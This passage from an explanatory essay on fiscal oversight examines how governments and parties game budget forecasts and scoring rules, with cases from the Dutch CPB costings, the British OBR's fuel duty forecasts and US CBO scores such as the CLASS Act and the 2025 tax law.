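This method still doesn't correct for why a country created its council when it did. Greece, Ireland and Portugal had the most over-optimistic forecasts in Frankel and Schreger's data, and their councils started work in 2010, 2011 and 2012, after the crisis and under outside pressure. EU law then required other members to give independent bodies a role in monitoring their budgets. So some of the least reliable forecasters got a council just after their worst years, when their errors would probably have shrunk anyway. The same problem arises with the Italian MPs who entered the fact-checking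 lottery after a bad week.

To help isolate the council's effect, Beetsma and colleagues looked for a factor that influenced whether a country had a council but didn't otherwise affect its forecasts. They tried several, including euro membership and the share of old people in the population, but found none suitable. They call their evidence tentative.

The newest study, *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), covers more countries. It uses forecasts that 55 European and Latin American governments made between 1998 and 2019. Because countries introduced their councils in different years, it compares those that had just done so with others that had not. Errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending all fell. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts took four or five.

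The delay is weak evidence that the effect is real. A return to normal after a crisis would probably show up sooner, whereas a council needs time to build a reputation that makes its criticism damaging. But the data end in 2019, so councils that started in 2014 or later provide little evidence about the slower gains. The study also measures accuracy, and a government can become more accurate without becoming more candid, for example by hiring better forecasters.

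Councils also differ in quality. VoxEU's *Debunking fiscal alchemy* raises the possibility that governments design some of them as smokescreens rather than to inform the public. Beetsma and colleagues tried separating old councils from new ones, and home-grown councils from those created under outside pressure, but the groups were too small to give reliable results.

EU law now gives fiscal councils compulsory tasks, and its "comply or explain" rule requires a government that rejects its council's assessment to say why. *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* (Grevesmühl, 2025) found that member states' readiness for the new law varied widely in May 2024.

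EU IFIs, a network of these councils, reported in its *European Fiscal Monitor, Summer 2025* (2025) that its members broadly considered their governments' growth and inflation forecasts plausible. Governments may have become more careful, or councils may be reluctant to challenge them, and we can only tell which by comparing the forecasts with the outcomes.

### Borrowing that the deficit leaves out

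Independent forecasts don't remove the incentive a deficit limit creates to forecast optimistically. Beetsma and colleagues found that budget forecasts became more optimistic as a country's fiscal rules became stricter, by about 0.3% of GDP for each point on an index of rule strength. Frankel and Schreger earlier found that strong national rules reduced the bias of euro governments whose deficits exceeded the 3% limit. The two studies cover different years and countries. The result from Beetsma and colleagues deserves somewhat more weight because they compare each country with itself over time.

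Once the actual deficit is published, people can see whether the forecast was too optimistic, unless the government can make that figure look smaller too. *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2006) looked for signs of this by comparing deficits with debt. If a government reports a deficit of €20 billion, its debt should rise by about €20 billion. If its debt rises by €30 billion, the unexplained €10 billion is called a stock-flow adjustment.

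The gap can arise, for example, when a state-owned railway loses €10 billion. If the government covers the loss with a subsidy, the deficit grows by the same amount. If the government instead borrows €10 billion to buy new shares in the railway, its debt grows but its deficit doesn't, because the accounts treat the shares as an asset. European accounting rules allow this only when the state expects a market return, which outsiders find hard to check.

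Many adjustments have legitimate causes. A fall in the currency raises the value of foreign-currency debt, and a government may receive money in a different year from the one in which it records it. These effects should mostly cancel out over time, but adjustments in the EU averaged 1.56% of GDP a year from 1981 to 2003. By 2003, Greece's debt was higher than its recorded deficits since 1980 implied by 43% of GDP, and Germany's by 15% of GDP.

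A large gap doesn't prove concealment. Finland had the largest, at 64% of GDP, partly because it used budget surpluses to buy assets instead of paying off debt. Von Hagen and Wolff therefore checked whether countries that bought more financial assets had larger gaps. They found a weak correlation of 0.21, which could easily be chance, but the test covered nine countries over seven years.

The main evidence is that governments' adjustments became systematically related to their deficits after the EU's deficit rules took effect, with larger adjustments making recorded deficits smaller. The pattern was strongest when a government would otherwise have gone over the limit. It was also especially strong for the part of the deficit caused by a weak economy, when spending cuts and tax rises hurt most. This fits an economic model in which governments hide more when a rule is harder to obey and less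 when getting caught would hurt them more.

Von Hagen and Wolff also cite research on American states, where politicians responded to constitutional spending limits by moving spending from the current budget, which the limits covered, to the investment budget, which they didn't. Other economists have since used the gap between debt and deficits to look for creative accounting. A watchdog that checks only the deficit would miss most creative accounting, much as a costing can miss whatever a party places outside the CPB's rules.

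### Britain's fuel duty

Since 2010 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's official forecasts, so ministers can no longer choose a convenient growth rate. It also examines its past errors every year, most recently in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). But by law its forecasts must reflect current government policy, which ministers decide.

Officially, fuel duty rises every year with the retail prices index, but no government has raised it that way since 2011. In spring 2022 the government also cut the rate by 5p a litre, calling the cut temporary. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, reports that ministers have now postponed the end of that cut five times.

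According to HM Treasury's *Budget 2025 Policy Costings* (2025), the government planned in November 2025 to restore the 5p in three steps: 1p in September 2026, 2p that December and 2p in March 2027. It then postponed the increase to January 2027, and in October 2026 postponed it again to July 2027. These changes cost £0.6 billion in 2026–27 and £0.8 billion in 2027–28, which earlier forecasts had counted as revenue.

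The duty is now due to jump from 52.95p to 60.59p a litre on 1 July 2027, a rise of more than 14% in one day. Each postponement has made the eventual increase larger and therefore harder to carry out, but forecasters still have to assume that it will happen.

OBR economists put the total cost of the freezes and the 5p cut at £139 billion between 2010–11 and 2027–28, compared with the stated policy of annual increases. The forecast error at any one time is smaller, because they correct the forecast whenever ministers announce another freeze. But if the duty stays frozen until 2029–30, borrowing that year will be £4.3 billion higher than forecast, which is more than a quarter of the £15 billion margin by which the government is on course to meet its main fiscal rule.

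HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) presents that £15 billion as a buffer and describes all its policies as "fully funded". Both claims depend on a tax rise that governments have repeatedly cancelled.

By contrast, the OBR leaves spending plans out of its forecast until they become firm policy. The government has said it intends to create a National Care Service in England, and the OBR quotes an earlier estimate by the Health Foundation, a research charity, that social care reform could cost between £3.5 billion and £17 billion a year. The forecast includes none of that cost because the government has not settled the design or the funding. Ministers therefore get credit for a tax rise they may never make, while their spending ambitions do not count against them.

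The OBR is open about this. Its report gives the figures for fuel duty and lists other "temporary" measures that ministers keep extending, including a limit in the benefits system that they have now extended for ten years running. If its economists instead assumed that ministers would break their word, they would have to guess which promises were sincere, and ministers could fairly accuse them of making political judgements. The CBO's current-law baseline has the same weakness. Publishing a second forecast that assumes governments will keep doing what they have done for years would avoid the guesswork and give the more realistic figure equal prominence.

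## How parties exploit costing rules, and how scorers respond

British ministers can make the public finances look better by promising a tax rise that they later cancel. Dutch parties have less room to do this because the CPB decides when their measures start. In the 2023 costing, CPB staff assumed that every measure began in 2025 and took full effect by 2028, so a party couldn't hide the cost of a promise by starting it late, a tactic used in some American bills. Bos and Teulings write that parties instead look for measures whose benefits the CPB counts but whose costs it leaves out, especially costs that arrive after the next cabinet's term. The CPB has closed many of these gaps, but each fix has drawbacks.

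### Moving the bill past the final year

Dutch workers pay income tax on their pensions but not on their pension contributions. Some parties have proposed reversing this, so that workers would pay tax on the contributions and receive the pension tax-free. Suppose a worker sets aside €1,000 of earnings thirty years before retiring, the tax rate is always 40%, and savings grow by 2% a year.

| Rule | Tax paid now | Tax paid in 30 years | Pension after tax |
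|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the pension | €0 | €725 | €1,087 |
| Tax the contributions | €400 | €0 | €1,087 |

The worker gets the same pension either way. The state is no richer, because €400 saved at 2% would grow to €725 in thirty years. But a costing that stops after four years shows €400 of new revenue, which a party can spend on other promises. If it does, the government in office thirty years later is €725 short.

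The cap on untaxed pension contributions that GroenLinks-PvdA proposed in 2025 has the same effect on a smaller scale. Several parties had proposed similar limits in 2023, when the costing had no long-term indicators. CPB staff counted the extra tax revenue and assumed that workers would spend a fifth of the income they no longer had to put into a pension, which raised consumption. They left the gain in current income out of the purchasing power figures, because the limits only move income from old age to the present, and mentioned the later loss of revenue in the text. A party could therefore still use a limit to improve its budget balance, but not its purchasing power figures.

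Cutting a temporary fund has a similar advantage. A party that scrapped the rest of the National Growth Fund in 2023 improved the budget in 2028 but not in the long run, because the fund would have run out anyway. In the 2028 tables, that saving looked the same as a permanent cut.

In the largest example in 2025, which involved no trick, five parties planned to spend an extra €6.3 billion on defence in 2030, rising to €19.3 billion in 2035 to meet the new NATO target. The tables for the next cabinet's term therefore included only about a third of the eventual cost.

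### New loopholes in the long-term figures

Scorers can respond by looking further ahead. From 2002 the CPB also calculated the "sustainability gap", roughly how much a government would have to cut spending or raise taxes to stop its debt from growing without limit as the population ages. If a party's plan left a gap, economists assumed a later tax rise, for example in 2040, and showed how much purchasing power future generations would lose.

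This gave parties a new incentive to propose measures that took effect only after the next term, which the CPB had not previously accepted. Such a measure could be the most valuable item in a plan, because it improved the long-term figures without costing any current voter anything. Bos and Teulings describe parties looking for proposals that would affect purchasing power as little as possible in the next term and reduce the sustainability gap as much as possible.

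One party proposed a €1 million cap on mortgage tax relief that would never rise with inflation. Hardly anyone owned a house above the cap. But if house prices rose by 3% a year, a home worth about €307,000 would reach it in forty years, and the state would collect large sums from people who had barely noticed the proposal. The CPB responded by ignoring any further growth of gradual changes after 2040.

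The CPB also required a measure to have real effects during the next term. A party could satisfy that rule on paper by raising the state pension age by one day at the end of the term and by five years about two decades later. CPB economists reject such a plan as illogical, because the one-day rise serves only to meet the requirement. They accept a two-year increase phased in by one month a year over 24 years.

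Bos and Teulings reason that countries do not rewrite their retirement rules every year, so a gradual increase in the retirement age that has already begun will probably continue. Governments do set tax rates every year, so the CPB was very reluctant to count a tax rise announced ten years ahead. The distinction is sensible, but it requires the scorer to judge which promises future politicians will keep. Bos and Teulings concede that this gives the scorer a lot of discretion, which is undesirable because critics can accuse it of acting like a politician, but they see no way to avoid it if the costing is to cover the long term.

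The 2025 costing covered the period to 2060 and still relied on such judgements. Seven of the ten parties chose at least one of two long-term savings on health care. One stops the automatic addition of new treatments to the basic insurance package, saving up to €7.7 billion a year. The other limits improvements in the quality of nursing homes as part of a new way of setting their rates, saving up to €5 billion. Both depend on future cabinets refusing improvements that patients will want.

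CPB economists credited these savings but, because the savings were uncertain, limited them to half of the relevant growth in spending. They also warned that access to care would become more unequal, since some people would buy the better care themselves. Crediting the savings is easier to defend than crediting a distant tax rise, which happens only if politicians act later. Once the law closes the insurance package, new treatments stay out unless politicians change it. Still, seven parties chose from the same two measures, which suggests how much the CPB's estimates may influence what parties propose.

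Coalitions face rules of this kind too, and the CPB has not applied them uniformly. The budget annex to the 2024 coalition agreement included amounts for years after the cabinet's term. CPB economists left them out, on the principle that a cabinet cannot govern "over het graf heen" (from beyond the grave). However, the CPB and PBL described the spending planned for 2031–2040 in their analysis of the 2026 agreement.

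### Costs that fall outside the budget

Some costs stay out of the figures because somebody other than the state pays them. In 2023 CPB staff could not assess bans and obligations on climate or the environment, and they did not report what households and companies would spend to comply. A party that replaced a subsidy for home insulation with a legal duty to insulate would have improved the budget, and the tables would not have shown the homeowners' bills. CPB warned in its report that such rules could impose substantial costs.

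Two years later the CPB, working with PBL, did count binding rules that had a direct and significant effect on emissions. But its purchasing power figures still left out subsidies to households, so losing an insulation subsidy did not lower a family's measured purchasing power. The figures included changes in energy tax or VAT only through the general price level.

Other proposals move money around without improving the state's finances. A party might sell government offices and lease them back, transfer the provinces' savings to the national treasury, or spend future gas revenue that the baseline already includes. The CPB ignores all of these. It also ignores savings that the national government can't impose on its own, such as a lower contribution to the European Union.

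In 2025 several parties wanted to put public money into a national investment institution. Like the railway shares described earlier, such an investment raises the debt but not the deficit. The CPB accepted that treatment on the assumption that the institution would operate at arm's length from ministers and aim for a return of at least 2%. It also left any extra private investment out of its economic projections, so parties got no credit for it.

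The CPB uses a blunter version of this approach for fraud. Parties often promise to fund their plans by catching more people who cheat on taxes or benefits. If a party doesn't specify what would change, the CPB records no savings. In practice, the party and the CPB often compromise. If the party sets aside, say, €300 million for better detection, the CPB credits it with exactly €300 million less fraud, so the party can promise more inspectors but can't use them to finance a tax cut. This removes the temptation to overstate savings, but the estimate will be wrong for almost any actual plan, since inspectors may recover much more or much less than they cost.

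Then there are the cuts that name no victim, which the CPB caps partly because past governments often found large ones too ambitious. The cap on central government was one of several in 2023:

| Unspecified cut | Maximum the CPB would credit, € billion |
|---|---|
| Central government organisation | 0.4 |
| Transfers to municipalities and provinces | 0.5 |
| Subsidies | 0.9 |
| Long-term care | 1.1 |
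| Hospitals, family doctors, mental health care and district nursing | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.3 |

A party could therefore find up to €3.3 billion without naming a service it would close or a subsidy it would end. This is a broader version of the "free money" that Bolhuis described. But the CPB does not let a party cut the municipalities' fund and add money to it at the same time, and it counts savings from an agreement with hospitals only if the government can impose them when the agreement fails.

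### What the counter-rules cost

The CPB sometimes has to invent a rule after parties have started preparing their plans. In 2010, for example, it capped cuts at 9% for some parts of central government, 6% for the rest, 20% for the general transfer to provinces and 10% for the transfer to municipalities, drawing partly on government reports that had just come out. Bos and Teulings acknowledge that changing rules during the process and setting ad hoc maximums makes the costing substantially more arbitrary. They argue that the costing's credibility then depends on how well the CPB explains the change and on the CPB's general reputation.

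Judgement can also affect a single party's results. In 2023 GroenLinks-PvdA planned to increase spending so much that CPB economists doubted whether employers could find enough workers within four years. They assumed that €1.1 billion of the money for government and health care would go unspent, which reduced the employment growth credited to the plan. Their doubt was reasonable, given the shortage of workers, but the CPB usually assumes that parties can introduce most measures on time, even when that is unlikely. It therefore had to decide when a plan was too big for that assumption.

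Wider coverage also requires judgement. Most research suggests that making school classes smaller costs a lot and achieves little, which implies that slightly larger classes would save money with little harm to pupils. If the CPB applied that estimate to any increase, classes of 1,000 would score as the best education policy. Bos and Teulings use this example to show that a scorer also needs to know how quickly the effect changes as a policy grows. They expect economists to need at least another decade to work that out after settling the size of the initial effect.

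These rules disadvantage untried ideas most. In 2023 JA21 wanted to change the tax on income from large shareholdings and introduce a capital gains tax on all types of assets. Both proposals might have had a substantial effect on the budget, but CPB staff could not quantify the effects and described them only in words. Bos and Teulings worry that scepticism about "free lunches" can protect small groups that profit from existing arrangements, because the effects of reforms that would take those profits away are often hard to estimate. A party with such a proposal has to fund its plans some other way, even if the proposal would work.

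The CPB could avoid much of this by costing only the direct effect on the budget, which requires the fewest assumptions, but parties could then use the tactic in the pension example again. If parties could opt out of difficult topics, they could have only their strong points analysed. The all-or-nothing rule of 2010 prevented this, but it demands more of parties in a system where they take part voluntarily.

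### Publishing the method or hiding it

Parties can look for loopholes only if they know how the CPB calculates. In 2023 CPB staff published their rules nineteen days before the parties' lists were due, along with examples of what typical measures do in the CPB's economic model. A party with a good economist could estimate many of its results before it submitted its list.

Secrecy would make gaming harder, but it would also turn the costing into the gamble Bos and Teulings warn against. A party that guessed the method wrong would look irresponsible for reasons unrelated to its plans. Parties would also have little chance to use the CPB's knowledge to improve their policies. Above all, a scorer that claims to rely on science has to let others reproduce its results. Outsiders could not tell whether a secret method was biased, or whether the CPB had applied it equally to every party.

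Publishing a scoring method does no harm where the method is right. If the CPB correctly estimates that one tax cut creates more jobs than another, a party that chooses the better one to improve its score also improves its policy. But publication also shows parties where what the method counts differs from what matters, and they can exploit the difference.

The CPB publishes its method but reserves the right to refuse a measure that merely exploits it. Bos and Teulings consider such an escape clause a minimum requirement for credibility. A party can therefore follow every published rule and still have its measure rejected. Publishing the method removes only some of the uncertainty that a secret method would create, but it does let the party use the rules to argue its case.

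Original proposals pose a related problem, because no published method can cover an idea that nobody has had yet. The CPB lets the party that invents a proposal keep the advantage until publication. Telling the other parties about the idea and its score earlier would leave them all with little to gain from inventing anything. The CPB could also exclude the idea on the ground that the other parties had no equal chance to use it, but it doesn't. In 2025, however, it left out some complicated measures because it had never analysed them before.

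Once the costing is published, everybody can see each party's measures and what they are worth. Bos and Teulings report that coalition negotiators use the costing as a database and like to borrow cuts and tax measures from other parties' plans. So a loophole one party finds is available to all of them at the next election, unless the CPB closes it first.

### Nuclear power in the 2025 manifestos

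A party can also exploit differences between its manifesto and the list it submits for costing, without manipulating the costing rules. Promises attract voters and savings make the list look better, so a party has reason to promise a popular project in its manifesto and remove the project's funding in its list.

Laka's *Inventarisatie van standpunten over kernenergie in de programma's van politieke partijen* (2025) accuses four parties of doing this. Laka, which campaigns against nuclear power, compared the manifestos with the CPB's costing. It says the CDA, D66, Volt and ChristenUnie took billions away from nuclear power, although their manifestos supported it. GroenLinks-PvdA would also scrap the state's nuclear fund, but that party opposes new plants.

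| Party | What the manifesto promised | Climate and environment spending in 2030, € billion compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CDA | Continue developing two new plants | +0.9 |
| D66 | Stay open to nuclear power if it is cost-effective | +5.2 |
| ChristenUnie | Two new large plants | +0.1 |
| Volt | Two large plants and more financial support | −2.4 |

The last column, taken from the 2025 costing by CPB economists, doesn't settle the matter. Three of the four parties raised climate spending overall, but a party can cut nuclear funding and spend more on something else in the same category. NVDE's *Bijlage kerngegevens per partij* (2025), an extract of the CPB's figures by a renewable energy association, suggests that the CDA moved money within the category. It lists increases of €0.8 billion for renewable energy subsidies and €0.8 billion for buying out livestock farms. Since the category's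 total rose by only €0.9 billion, the party must have cut at least €0.7 billion elsewhere in it. Those cuts are compatible with Laka's claim, but the figures don't show that they fell on nuclear power.

Laka gives no amounts and doesn't say which entries in the CPB's lists its claim relies on, so for now the claim remains an accusation by a group with a strong interest in the subject.

Even if the cuts are real, they would not contradict all four manifestos equally. D66 promised very little. The CDA and ChristenUnie wanted two plants, while the €14 billion that the state had reserved was for four, according to the GroenLinks-PvdA manifesto, so they could ask for less money without contradicting themselves. A cut would be hardest to explain for Volt, which also wanted two large plants but promised more financial support for nuclear power.

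Timing may be another explanation. The Climate Fund, which pays for part of the Dutch energy transition, has a separate budget heading for nuclear energy. Rijksoverheid's *M Klimaatfonds* (2025), the fund's budget for 2026, shows no spending under that heading. If construction is late, a party could remove money planned for the years up to 2030, improve its costing and leave a later cabinet to put the money back. That would be the same manoeuvre as the pension reversal, but the published totals do not show that any party intended it.

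The CDA and D66 went on to govern with the VVD. In their 2026 coalition agreement, the three parties promise to keep working towards at least four new plants with the budget available in the Climate Fund. That is more than the CDA had promised in its manifesto, and much more than D66 had promised in its own.

Laka found a similar contradiction in the manifesto of the PVV, which promised both to support new nuclear plants and to abolish the Climate Fund. Anybody who read both promises could see the problem, but the PVV had not submitted its plans for costing, so voters had no official figure for the missing money.

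## How US bills are written to fit the score

Congress has tied its own procedures to CBO's scores, so a senator who finds a gap in CBO's rules may get a law, while a Dutch party that finds one in the CPB's rules gets a better-looking table. A bill that scores too high can lose its protection from the filibuster, the tactic that lets 41 of the 100 senators block most legislation, and can trigger automatic spending cuts. Drafters have responded by writing bills around the ten years that CBO counts.

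### From bill to number

A bill's score is the total change it would make to the baseline over ten years, with JCT supplying the tax figures. Laws passed in 1974 and 1985 set the baseline's assumptions, so CBO's director can't drop one even if it is unrealistic. A conventional score includes people's responses to a bill, such as selling shares before a tax rise, but assumes that the size of the economy doesn't change.

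Scoring a bill takes a lot of judgement. In *Broken Budgeting*, Sarin gives the example of a 2021 proposal for universal preschool. Staff had to predict which states would join and how many parents would enrol their children, and decide whether to count the extra tax from parents who went back to work. Their estimate was $109 billion over ten years. Scorers describe such figures as the middle of a range, about as likely to be too high as too low, but Congress's rules treat them as exact.

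### What a high score sets off

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The main exception is reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass tax and spending changes. *DHS Funding, the Senate Budget Resolution, and a Reconciliation Primer*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, describes its limits. Congress first adopts a budget resolution, which sets how much each committee's part of the bill may add to the deficit. Under the Byrd rule, the bill also can't add to deficits in any year after the period the resolution covers, usually ten years. A party with 53 senators can pass its bill alone if the score stays within both limits, but otherwise it needs opposition votes.

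The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 is tougher on paper, but its limits and exemptions can make the required cuts impossible. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must average the cost of each session's new laws over five years and over ten. If either average adds to the deficit, OMB must cancel spending equal to the larger one in the coming year. CBO (2025) calculated that the 2025 tax law would add an average of $415 billion a year over five years and $339 billion over ten, so OMB would have to cancel $415 billion in 2026. But the act limits cuts to Medicare, the health programme for older people, to 4%, which was $45 billion. It also exempts Social Security and programmes for people with low incomes. That left $370 billion to cut from accounts that held only about $120 billion.

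Congress has always passed another law to reduce or avoid the cuts. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) shows that a spending law of November 2025 reset both totals to zero, as another law had done a year earlier. The limits on reconciliation have mattered far more, and so have ceilings that presidents set for themselves, such as Barack Obama's promise that health reform would not add to the deficit.

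### Evidence that scores change bills

Congressional staff who draft bills say that scores affect the text. Sarin quotes a 2014 study of these staff by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Abbe Gluck, who found that drafters "routinely change bill text to bring legislation within a budgetary goal". One drafter told them that in tax and spending programmes "you live and die by the score". In 2021 members of Congress refused to vote on President Biden's main social spending bill until CBO had scored it.

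Drafters can meet a budget target by cutting costs or by hiding them, and Congress has done both with Medicare. For years a formula threatened to cut doctors' pay, and lawmakers kept postponing the cuts, often for a year at a time. They found savings to pay for these delays 98% of the time, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Playing By the (Budget) Rules*, a guide to budget gimmicks from a group that campaigns for lower deficits. When lawmakers scrapped the formula in 2015, they covered only part of the cost. The gap was $140 billion in the first decade and more than $500 billion over two decades, because the savings grew more slowly than doctors' pay.

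The drug benefit that Congress added to Medicare in 2003 looks even more like a bill written to reach a number. President George W. Bush had set a ceiling of $400 billion over ten years, and CBO estimated the cost at $395 billion. Saldin (2014) notes in *Gaming the Congressional Budget Office* that the first two years together cost only about $10 billion, while the tenth cost $65 billion. Shortly after Bush signed the law, it emerged that his administration had suppressed its own estimate of $534 billion. Independent scores are usually less flattering than the government's own, but in this case CBO's lower estimate helped the bill pass.

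### Moving costs past the tenth year

The simplest way to lower the official cost of a tax cut is to have it expire. In 2017 the Republicans' budget resolution allowed $1.5 trillion of tax cuts, and the Byrd rule barred them from adding to deficits after the ten-year budget window. They therefore set the personal income tax cuts to end after 2025, while insisting that they did not intend to let them lapse.

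The tax cuts of 2001 were phased in slowly and had an expiry date. The law reduced the estate tax gradually and abolished it only in 2010. That part of the law cost $138 billion over ten years, including $54 billion in the tenth year.

Congress can also change the date of a payment. American companies pay insurance premiums to a federal agency that protects workers' pensions. A 2015 budget deal moved the due date for the 2025 premiums from October to 15 September. The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, so the change moved $2.6 billion in premiums from the eleventh year into the tenth, where it counted as savings. The companies paid no more. The pay-as-you-go rules already banned some such date changes, but not this one.

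A subtler version involves companies' own pension contributions, which they can deduct from taxable profits. In 2014 Congress temporarily let companies contribute less, which raised their taxable profits and brought in $19 billion over seven years. The catch-up contributions would cost the Treasury almost $13 billion over the next four years, and probably another $7 billion later. Overall, the measure raised roughly nothing. It still scored as a gain of $6.4 billion, and Congress spent all of it on highways. Dutch parties have tried much the same thing with pension taxes.

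### The CLASS Act, from score to repeal

The Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS) Act would have created public insurance for long-term care, such as a nursing home or daily help with washing and dressing, and collected premiums for years before paying any benefits. Several earlier plans had failed, mostly because of their cost, and some prominent liberals blamed long-term care for dragging down President Clinton's health reform. This time, Saldin writes, about 15 representatives of disability and elderly groups met every week in Senator Edward Kennedy's office to design a scheme that needed no outside money.

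Anybody who earned at least $1,200 a year could join. Premiums depended on age but not on health, and students and people in poverty would pay $5 a month. After paying in for five years, a member who needed care would receive $50 to $100 a day for life. Because membership was voluntary, the people most likely to join were those who expected to need care soon, and the healthy people whose premiums would have to support them had little reason to. Premiums would then have to rise, which would drive away more of the healthy members.

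Because of the five-year wait, the score didn't show this problem. Suppose such a scheme collects $10 billion a year and pays nothing for five years. Benefits are $4 billion in the sixth year and rise by $4 billion each year after that. By the end of the tenth year the scheme has collected $100 billion and paid out $60 billion, so it scores as a saving of $40 billion. But it pays out more than it collects from the eighth year on, and its reserve runs out in the thirteenth.

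CBO scored CLASS as saving $72 billion over ten years, more than half of the $132 billion it projected for the whole Affordable Care Act. It also warned that the programme would add to deficits "in a large and growing fashion" starting a few years after that period. In December 2009 Obama cited CBO's verdict as proof that health reform would reduce the deficit.

Senator Kent Conrad, a Democrat, called CLASS a "Ponzi scheme of the first order". After pressure from the Republican senator Judd Gregg and others, Congress barred the programme from starting until the government certified that it would be financially sound for 75 years. This condition made it doubtful that CLASS would ever begin, but it did not change the score.

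Obama signed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010. About 19 months later Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, announced that her department had found no way to make CLASS work, and Congress repealed CLASS at the start of 2013. A senior White House official said it was no more central to the reform than the rear wiper is to a car. Connie Garner, the Kennedy aide who had led the work on CLASS, replied that it had been very important to the White House during the debate.

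Saldin argues that the designers chose the five-year wait to get a better score, hoping that Congress would repair the programme once it existed. Saldin cites the length of the wait as evidence, because private policies rarely make people wait more than 100 days. But private insurers can turn away applicants who are already ill, and CLASS could not, so it had a better reason to make people wait. Saldin also calls CLASS politically essential to health reform. It did improve the score a lot, but on Saldin's own figures the reform would still have scored as saving $60 billion without it.

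CBO's staff got the number right and printed the warning beside it, but politicians repeated only the number. A longer window would have made this programme's later costs visible, but so would a rule requiring politicians to give the final-year cost along with the total.

### Tax inspectors who earn nothing on paper

Scoring rules can also deny credit to a measure that probably would improve the budget. Tax enforcement is the usual example, because audits recover unpaid tax and discourage cheating. In March 2025 Congress cancelled $20.2 billion set aside for enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority. OMB acknowledges in its report that this will reduce revenue, but the scoring rules require it to leave the loss out of its totals, so a party that cuts enforcement doesn't have to replace the lost revenue. The rules also exclude the revenue expected from hiring more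 inspectors, which means a party can't use it to pay for anything else.

The rules are meant to stop politicians from paying for real spending with hopeful guesses. President Trump's budget for 2019 counted on saving almost $140 billion over ten years by reducing improper payments, such as benefits paid to the wrong people. The proposal had little detail, and CBO had given a similar one no credit the year before. A version from the Obama administration scored only $2 billion in its final year. The CPB handles the same problem by assuming that fraud detection saves exactly what it costs, which is just as arbitrary but more favorable to parties that want more inspectors.

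Sarin, a Yale law professor who previously worked on tax collection at the Treasury, sees a wider bias against programmes whose benefits come slowly. Money spent on small children can't raise their earnings within ten years, so it scores as a pure cost. Sarin blames Congress's rules for this, not the staff who apply them. The point about children is sound, but the ten-year window doesn't consistently work against social programmes. It made both CLASS and the Medicare drug benefit look better by leaving out their later costs.

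### The 2025 tax law

Republicans had written their 2017 tax cuts to expire in 2025. They wanted to make the cuts permanent through reconciliation, but doing so would have broken both of reconciliation's limits if scored against a current-law baseline. Ritz and Kilander (2025), of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, estimated that making the cuts permanent would add roughly $4.6 trillion to the national debt over a decade.

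Senate Republicans proposed measuring the bill against current policy instead, so that the extension would score zero. *S. Con. Res. 7*, an early Senate budget resolution from that year, listed the change in revenue compared with current policy as $0 for every year up to 2034.

Republican leaders first planned to put the question to the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, but dropped the idea in April. Instead, Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, intended to use his legal authority to determine "that current policy will be the budget baseline regarding taxation", as quoted in the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Current Policy Baseline Explainer* (2025).

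In the 1990s, lawmakers had already written instructions into bills telling CBO how to score them, a practice called directed scorekeeping. Saldin reports that these instructions shifted CBO's projections for the 2000 budget by $17 billion in the House and $16 billion in the Senate. Graham's baseline shifted about twenty times as much money per year. In 2000, Congress made directed scorekeeping easier to challenge, and it largely disappeared.

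The new baseline assumed that 26 provisions of the 2017 law would continue. On 28 June, CBO (2025) published a score against it that showed the whole Senate bill reducing deficits by $508 billion. A day later, CBO published a second score, against its usual baseline. Most of the difference came from the Finance Committee's part of the bill, which contained the tax cuts. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to the Budget Committee's senior Democrat, answered the two questions on which the bill's passage depended.

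| The Finance Committee's part of the bill | Against current law | Against the Senate's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Change in deficits, 2025–2034 | Nearly $3.5 trillion higher | $0.3 trillion lower |
| Within the $1.5 trillion limit? | No | Yes |
| Adds to deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |

On the same day, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, asked the Senate to confirm that Graham could set the baseline. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, warned that this meant going "nuclear" on the reconciliation process, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate spars over Trump agenda budget tactic as Democrats cry 'hypocrisy'* (2025). The Republicans had enough votes, and Trump signed the law on 4 July.

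CBO's final estimate was that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, measured against current law. Measured against a current-policy baseline, the same law would reduce deficits by $366 billion, a difference of about $3.8 trillion, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

### How half the cost disappears

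Suppose Congress cuts taxes by $100 billion a year for five years and then extends the cut for another five. The government loses $1 trillion over the ten years, however the cut is scored.

| Scores, $ billion | When first passed | When extended | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law both times | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Current policy both times | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Current law first, current policy second | 500 | 0 | 500 |

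Either baseline counts the full cost if Congress sticks to it. A consistent current-policy baseline would treat the cut as permanent from the start and count all ten years of its cost. Half the cost goes uncounted only if Congress relies on the expiry date when it passes the cut and ignores that date when it extends it. Republicans did this with the 2017 cuts. Soon after the 2017 law passed, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget suggested scoring temporary policies as permanent, but only in new laws, because otherwise some costs would never be counted.

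The 2025 law also included new temporary tax breaks, such as those for tips and overtime pay, and the Senate's baseline assumed they would expire on schedule. The American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* puts the law's cost at $4.1 trillion including interest, plus $858 billion if ten of its temporary provisions were made permanent. In *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit*, Democrats on the House Budget Committee objected to the Senate's "internally inconsistent assumptions about expiring policies." Their wording is partisan, but they describe the method accurately.

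### The case for each baseline

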